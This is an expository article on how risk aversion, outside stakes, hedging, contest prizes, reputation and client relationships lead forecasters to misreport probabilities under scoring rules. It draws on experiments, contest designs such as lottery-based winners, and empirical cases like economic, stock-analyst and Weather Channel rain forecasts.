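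The flat-fee group was the least biased, though its reports varied more. This doesn't show that flat fees generally produce better forecasts, because these subjects had no side payoff and the task required little research.

Risk aversion doesn't explain all the errors. When the event depended on the sum of the two dice, which makes its probability harder to work out, the control group's curve gives 76% for a true probability of 90%. The difference between groups is therefore better evidence about the effect of stakes than any one group's error.

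Two more groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. A winning bet returned twice the amount in one group and four times the amount in the other. Based on the curves, these groups reported a 90% event as 78% and 73% likely, respectively. Subjects who bet more on an event also tended to understate its probability more, which fits the insurance motive. However, their reports never became completely flat, and on average they bet something even on unlikely events.

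### Players who forecast their opponents

Experimental economists often ask people to play a game and predict what the other players will do. The game gives each player a stake in what they are predicting. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) tested whether players hedge by comparing groups paid for both tasks with groups paid for only one task, chosen at random.

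The first experiment used a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. Sixty students in London each guessed how many of nine others would repay that trust, then decided whether to trust someone themselves. A student who wanted to hedge would trust and give a pessimistic guess, to earn money from the guess if the trust wasn't repaid.

Nobody seems to have hedged. Of the 30 students paid for both tasks, 16 chose to trust, compared with 17 of the 30 paid for one. Those who trusted guessed that, on average, 6.13 of the other nine would repay their trust in the first group, and 6.18 in the second. However, the incentive to hedge was weak and the opportunity was hard to spot.

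The second experiment, in Copenhagen, made the opportunity to hedge obvious. Two players each chose X or Y, and their choices earned points only if they differed: 16 for the player who chose X and 14 for the player who chose Y. Each player could also earn up to 15 points for guessing the other's choice. A player who chose X and confidently guessed that the other would also choose X was sure to earn 15 or 16 points.

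| | Paid for both tasks | Paid for one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 40 | 74 |
| Made a confident guess that hedged their choice | 13 (32.5%) | 12 (16.2%) |
| Explained the chance to hedge afterwards | 15 (37.5%) | 2 (2.7%) |

The difference in hedging choices is borderline significant, but the players' explanations make it more convincing. Eleven of the 40 made the hedging choice and explained the opportunity to hedge, while none of the 74 did both.

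Some players saw the opportunity to hedge and expected others to take it, so they chose Y and guessed X, hoping to win 29 points from an opponent who was hedging. Paying for the forecasts had changed how they played the game, even though they didn't hedge themselves.

In their Copenhagen experiment, Blanco and colleagues made the payment for guesses rise linearly with stated confidence because this made hedging easier to detect. Such a payment isn't a proper score, and it encourages extreme answers. The experiment shows that people can recognise and use a hedge, but it doesn't measure how far a Brier forecast would move.

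### Paying in lottery tickets

A designer can remove the risk in the score by paying the forecaster in lottery tickets, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggested for people who dislike risk. In a Brier version, she wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − squared error. An honest report gives her the best chance of winning, which she wants however much she dislikes risk.

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, trace the idea of lottery payment to Cedric Smith in 1961. They prove that no scheme of fixed money payments can elicit probabilities from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, show that lottery payment works with any bounded proper score, provided the forecaster treats her beliefs as ordinary probabilities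 and prefers a higher chance of the better prize.

The prize must also be worth the same to her in both outcomes, which an outside stake can prevent. Suppose the resort owner has $100 in savings, earns $100 more if it snows, and can win a $100 prize. Without snow, the prize would double her money from $100 to $200. With snow, it would raise her money only from $200 to $300. Under logarithmic utility, it is worth ln 2 = 0.693 to her in the first case and ln 1.5 = 0.405 in the second. At a belief of 0.5, her best report is

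0.405/(0.405 + 0.693) = 0.37.

With the same savings and a $100 score paid in cash, she would report 0.41, so the lottery makes her report slightly worse.

Armantier and Treich note that the method works if the stake is also paid in lottery tickets. Snow then raises her chance of winning by a fixed amount that her report can't change. An experimenter can arrange this in a laboratory, but a resort's customers pay in money.

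It is also unclear whether lottery payments in practice make people act as if they were indifferent to risk. Schlag and van der Weele cite one experiment that raised doubts about this, and later ones in which the payments at least moved people closer to indifference.

### A score designed for a known attitude to risk

A designer who knows how the forecaster values money can adjust the payments themselves. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) worked out which scores are proper for someone with exponential utility and a known degree of risk aversion, θ. They convert each payment s into e^(−θs), which is smaller when the forecaster is better off. A score is proper exactly when these converted payments lie on the tangents to a positive concave curve, whereas Savage's construction uses tangents to a convex curve.

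They also identify the scores that stay proper for every degree of risk aversion. Apart from reports of exactly 0 or 1, such a score either ignores the report or pays one amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a lower amount if it doesn't, as the mayor's payment with a sharp corner at 0.5 does. Her report therefore reveals at most whether she thinks the event's probability is above or below one half.

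In their model, the forecaster is an analyst who receives the score, minus the cost of any research, and has no other stake in the project's success. An investor who knew the size of such a stake could deduct it from the payment for success, if the limits on payments allowed, and then use their result. If the investor didn't know it, the example of Ann and Beth would apply, since both have exponential utility.

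Even the score that works for every degree of risk aversion can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the event. Suppose the resort owner, who has $100 in savings, is asked which outcome is more likely and wins $100 if the one she names happens. The prize is worth more to her without snow, so she says "no snow" unless she thinks the probability of snow is above about 0.63.

### Paying for one task at random

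In the Copenhagen game, suppose a player thinks the other is 60% likely to choose Y. If she chooses X, confidently guesses Y and is paid for both tasks, she has a 60% chance of 31 points and otherwise gets nothing. Hedging gives her 15 or 16 points for certain, which she may prefer. If the experimenter instead doubles the payments and pays for one task chosen by a coin toss, her first plan gives her a 60% chance of about 30 points, while hedging gives her only a 50% chance of about the same amount.

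Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Paul Healy show that this method works in general only if replacing the result of any one task with a result the person prefers always makes the whole arrangement better for her. Some of the Copenhagen players seem to have violated this condition. Four who were paid for only one task still hedged, and explained that they wanted to be sure of being right in at least one task. Blanco and colleagues suggest that they hedged because they preferred the known odds of the coin toss to the unknown odds of the other player's choice.

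Paying for only one task, chosen at random, removes the incentive to hedge between tasks, but the score itself remains risky. If an experimenter flipped a coin to decide whether to pay the resort owner for her forecast or for the snow, the owner would again report 0.5 at a belief of 0.5. At a belief of 0.75 she would still report 0.66, as she does without a stake, unless the score were paid in lottery tickets. The experimenter also has to control both payments, but a real resort earns money from snow whichever task the coin picks.

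When the report itself changes the other payoff, random payment doesn't help at all. Take the earlier forecaster who cares only about expected money and overstates by 0.10 when she receives both a $100 Brier score and a bonus of $20 × r. If a coin toss decides which one she receives, her expected payoff is

½ × (score) + ½ × (bonus).

The coin toss halves both incentives but leaves their ratio the same, so she still overstates by 0.10. Doubling both payments to compensate doesn't change the ratio either.

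An uneven draw between the score and the bonus would change how much the forecaster overstates. If the score counted 90% of the time and the bonus only 10%, she would overstate by about 0.011. But a designer who could withhold the bonus 90% of the time could probably abolish it altogether. If he controls only the score and pays it half the time without increasing it, while someone else always pays the bonus, she overstates by 0.20.

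## What do forecasters do when rank, reputation or clients also pay them?

Most professional forecasters aren't paid by score. They win prizes for beating other forecasters or attract employers and clients by seeming well informed, and some earn more when a forecast pleases the company it concerns. Even when forecasts are scored with a proper scoring rule, a prize for the best score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs.

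### A prize for the best score

Suppose Carol and David forecast the same event, and whoever has the better Brier score wins a prize. Carol believes the event has a probability of 0.8 and expects David to report 0.9. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses these beliefs to show that such a prize can reward exaggeration. If Carol reports 0.8, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.91, she wins if it does happen, so her chance rises to 80%. Reporting 0.91 instead of 0.8 worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.012.

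David would then want to report more than 0.91, Carol would want to go higher still, and they would stop only when both reported 1. If a coin toss settles ties, each has an even chance of winning at that point. Neither can do better by reporting less, although neither is certain that the event will happen.

An honest forecaster with moderate beliefs may have no chance of winning a contest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice never wins, even though she is the best forecaster of the three. She could get an even chance of winning by reporting 0 or 1.

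Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model a forecaster who values a mix of the two and find that she typically reports a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

For example, suppose she receives $100 × (1 − squared error), plus $20 if she beats an honest rival who has separate evidence. If the rival's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are well calibrated, the rival reports less than r with probability r² when the event happens, and more than r with probability (1 − r)² when it doesn't. A forecaster with belief p who reports r therefore wins with probability

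p·r² + (1 − p)(1 − r)².

Her expected total is highest at r = 1.5p − 0.25, or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. If she believes the probability is 0.6, she reports 0.65, and if she believes it is 0.8, she reports 0.95. She reports honestly only when her belief is 0, 0.5 or 1. If winning were worth more than $100, she would report only 0 or 1.

When she reports 0.95, the event happens only 80% of the time, so she looks overconfident even though her beliefs are well calibrated. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out this effect and show how a decision maker can correct for it. A reader who knew her incentives could work back from 0.95 to 0.8.

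In a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning contests, contestants gave the probability of each possible result in a US college basketball tournament. Prizes depended on contestants' rank rather than directly on their scores. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Because he explained his method, we know that he chose his entry strategically rather than by mistake.

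### When a contest covers many questions

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster may have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than she believes, however many events there are. Luck matters less when there are more events, but that isn't always enough to make contestants honest.

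For example, suppose a contest covers ten independent events, each with a probability of 0.8, and the forecaster with the better total Brier score wins. One forecaster knows the probabilities, and her only rival reports 0.5 every time. If she reports 0.8 each time, she wins as long as no more than three events fail to happen, which has a probability of about 88%. If she reports 0.6, she still wins with four failures, which raises her chance of winning to about 97%. Reporting 0.6 worsens her expected score, but she already expects to beat her rival, so she gains by making her result depend less on luck.

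In a contest, a forecaster who expects to lose may need a bold report to have any chance of winning, while one who expects to win may prefer to keep her report close to her rivals'. But Monroe and colleagues prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the only best report. Given her rivals' reports, a forecaster's report on one event determines only whether she wins if the event happens and whether she wins if it doesn't. There are four possible combinations, but she can report any number between 0 and 1, so many different reports must lead to the same result.

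Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances always add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance rises in proportion to her own proper score, and her report can't change the other terms, so she does best by reporting honestly. The formula adapts a payment rule from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Like other rules that pay in lottery tickets, it also works for people who dislike risk.

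In the first example, Carol now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8 and 49.9% if she reports 0.91, so honesty is better by only 0.6 percentage points. The lottery also picks the best forecaster less reliably. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning a single lottery.

Witkowski and colleagues improve on this by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. Honesty is still optimal if forecasters think learning about one event tells them nothing about the others. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost always wins.

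Frongillo and colleagues worked out how many events are enough, and proposed a second method that needs fewer. In this method, one lottery at the end picks the winner, and each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to e^(η × total score). A small η makes the lottery less sensitive to any one score, which keeps reports close to the truth but gives weaker forecasters a better chance.

Their formulas give the following numbers of events, each enough for a 95% chance that the winner's average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

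| Contestants | Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | One lottery per event | One lottery at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer events may often be enough. But Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events needed grows in proportion to n log n with one lottery per event, compared with log n for the other two methods.

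The single lottery at the end keeps forecasters only approximately honest. With η at 0.0025, the value used for these figures, a forecaster's best report is always within 0.01 of her belief. But at that value the lottery favors better scores too weakly to suit an ordinary contest. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 events. If one contestant had scored 0.1 more per event than another, she would have been only about 1.8 times as likely to win. Raising η to 0.025 would have made her about 300 times as likely to win, but the guarantee would then have allowed reports to differ from beliefs by up to 0.1.

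These results also assume that events are independent, but the possible games in a tournament, for example, are not. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) begins to extend the results to correlated events.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, say that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has used either kind of lottery. They think one important reason is that organisers don't want to choose winners at random. Their own method, which has no lottery, combines the other contestants' forecasts in whatever way best fits the known outcomes, then scores each person against that combined forecast instead of the actual outcome. So someone who gave a 6% chance to an event whose true chance was 5% doesn't lose heavily just because it happened.

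On real forecasting data, this method predicted people's performance on other questions better than the usual scoring did. The case that it keeps forecasters honest is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores everyone against the true probabilities, but an average of other people's forecasts only approximates those probabilities. They concede that the incentives of the actual method are hard to analyse.

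### Forecasters who want to seem well informed

Concern for reputation can push forecasts towards the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, study forecasters who predict a number, such as economic growth, rather than a probability. Clients later see the true figure and use it to judge how good each forecaster's private information was.

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and a forecaster's own research points to 4%. If her research is as reliable as the general view, her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who expect honesty will work out that her research pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, so she thinks the 4% figure will probably turn out to be too high. She would look better informed if clients thought her research had pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster whose research pointed to 3% would predict 2.5%, so she predicts 2.5%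 instead of 3%.

Clients who understand this will stop taking such forecasts literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in equilibrium the forecaster can't reveal everything she knows. In one equilibrium, she reveals only whether her research points above or below the general view. If the general view is 2%, and both it and her research have a typical error of one percentage point, she in effect predicts either 2.56% or 1.44%. Neither figure is biased, given what clients can infer, but she makes the same forecast whether her research points to 2.1% or 4%.

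Clients could avoid this by promising to judge her only by how far her forecast is from the result, since she would then do best by forecasting honestly. But they have little reason to keep that promise, because they want to know how good her information is.

The result also depends on the forecaster not knowing her own ability. Forecasters with better information have more reason to disagree with the general view, so one who knows she is good may exaggerate her disagreement to show it.

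Contests push forecasts away from the consensus. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, very many forecasters compete to be closest to the true figure, and those who get it right share the prize. Moving slightly further from the consensus than the honest forecast barely reduces the chance of being right, but it reduces how many others are likely to share the prize. With the same evidence as before, the forecaster predicts about 3.24% instead of 3%.

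This exaggeration can help someone who simply averages the forecasts. Each honest forecaster gives weight to the general view, so the average relies on it too heavily. If growth is 4% in this example, many honest forecasts would average 3%, while the contest forecasts would average 3.24%. Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and others that reaches the same conclusion. They also point out that better ways of combining forecasts can make good use of honest ones.

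### Do economic forecasters exaggerate?

In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) looked for these effects in 1,318 forecasts of annual US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimated the weight forecasters gave to their own information from how much forecasts and growth each varied and how closely the two moved together. The weight was about 0.27, while an honest forecaster would have used 0.13. A forecaster whose own research pointed to growth two points above the general view would have raised her forecast by about 0.54 points instead of 0.27.

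That pattern fits a contest better than a concern for reputation. But the magazine published forecasters' names and didn't pay them by a proper score, so the study can't show how they would have responded to one. It also can't separate strategy from error, because forecasters who overrate their own research would produce the same pattern. The estimate assumes that each year's growth comes from the same distribution, which Marinovic and colleagues admit may be unrealistic.

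Anonymous forecasts might help separate the two explanations, because a forecaster gains no publicity from them. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in an anonymous survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia varied even more than those in the magazine, which seems to be evidence against publicity as the cause. However, people in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same figures they prepared for publication.

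### Analysts who need access to companies

Stock analysts' forecasts are often too optimistic about the companies they cover. In a 2001 study, Terence Lim linked this to analysts' need for information from those companies' managers. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik reported in 2003 that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers, even after controlling for accuracy. Marinovic and colleagues review both studies. These analysts weren't paid by a proper score, and they predicted earnings, not probabilities.

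Paying analysts for accuracy wouldn't necessarily remove this bias. Suppose an analyst's earnings forecasts have a typical error of 10 cents a share without help from managers and 8 cents with it, so her average squared error is 100 without help and 64 with it. If managers help only analysts whose forecasts are 4 cents too high, the bias adds 16 to her squared error, raising it to 80. That is still below 100, so an analyst who cares only about squared error would accept the bias.

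Analysts may choose to cover companies they sincerely like, so their optimism alone doesn't show that they are misreporting. The link with careers shows that they have a motive to misreport, but not that they act on it. Mergers between brokerage firms provide better evidence because they change how many analysts compete to cover a company. Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied such mergers and found in 2010 that forecasts were less biased where there was more competition. This is hard to explain if the optimism was only an honest mistake.

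### A broadcaster's rain forecasts

The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster, used to overstate small chances of rain. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 places with the recorded weather between November 2004 and January 2006. When it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its forecasts of between 40% and 90% for the next few days were fairly accurate.

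A commercial broadcaster depends on its audience rather than its Brier score, and viewers may mind unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day. This would give forecasters a reason to overstate small chances of rain. The loss of accuracy was small, because reporting 0.20 instead of 0.055 worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.02.

But Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist at the company, suggest a different cause. Forecasters there changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, and software then adjusted the numbers to fit. The software counted any probability below 30% as dry and seems to have treated all of these as nearly equivalent.

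Forecasts can overstate the chance of rain on average without a forecaster trying to please anyone. Staff rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet those for eight days ahead overstated the chance of rain by an average of 5.2 percentage points, the same as the same-day forecasts. Those for seven days ahead slightly understated it. Staff editing did, however, make same-day forecasts of a small chance of rain less accurate.

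*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) followed this up with almost 13 million forecasts that three providers made between 2008 and 2010. In the US Northeast, rain followed 17% of the Weather Channel's 20% forecasts and 11% of its 0% forecasts. These figures combine forecasts made up to nine days ahead, so they don't show whether the same-day problem persisted.
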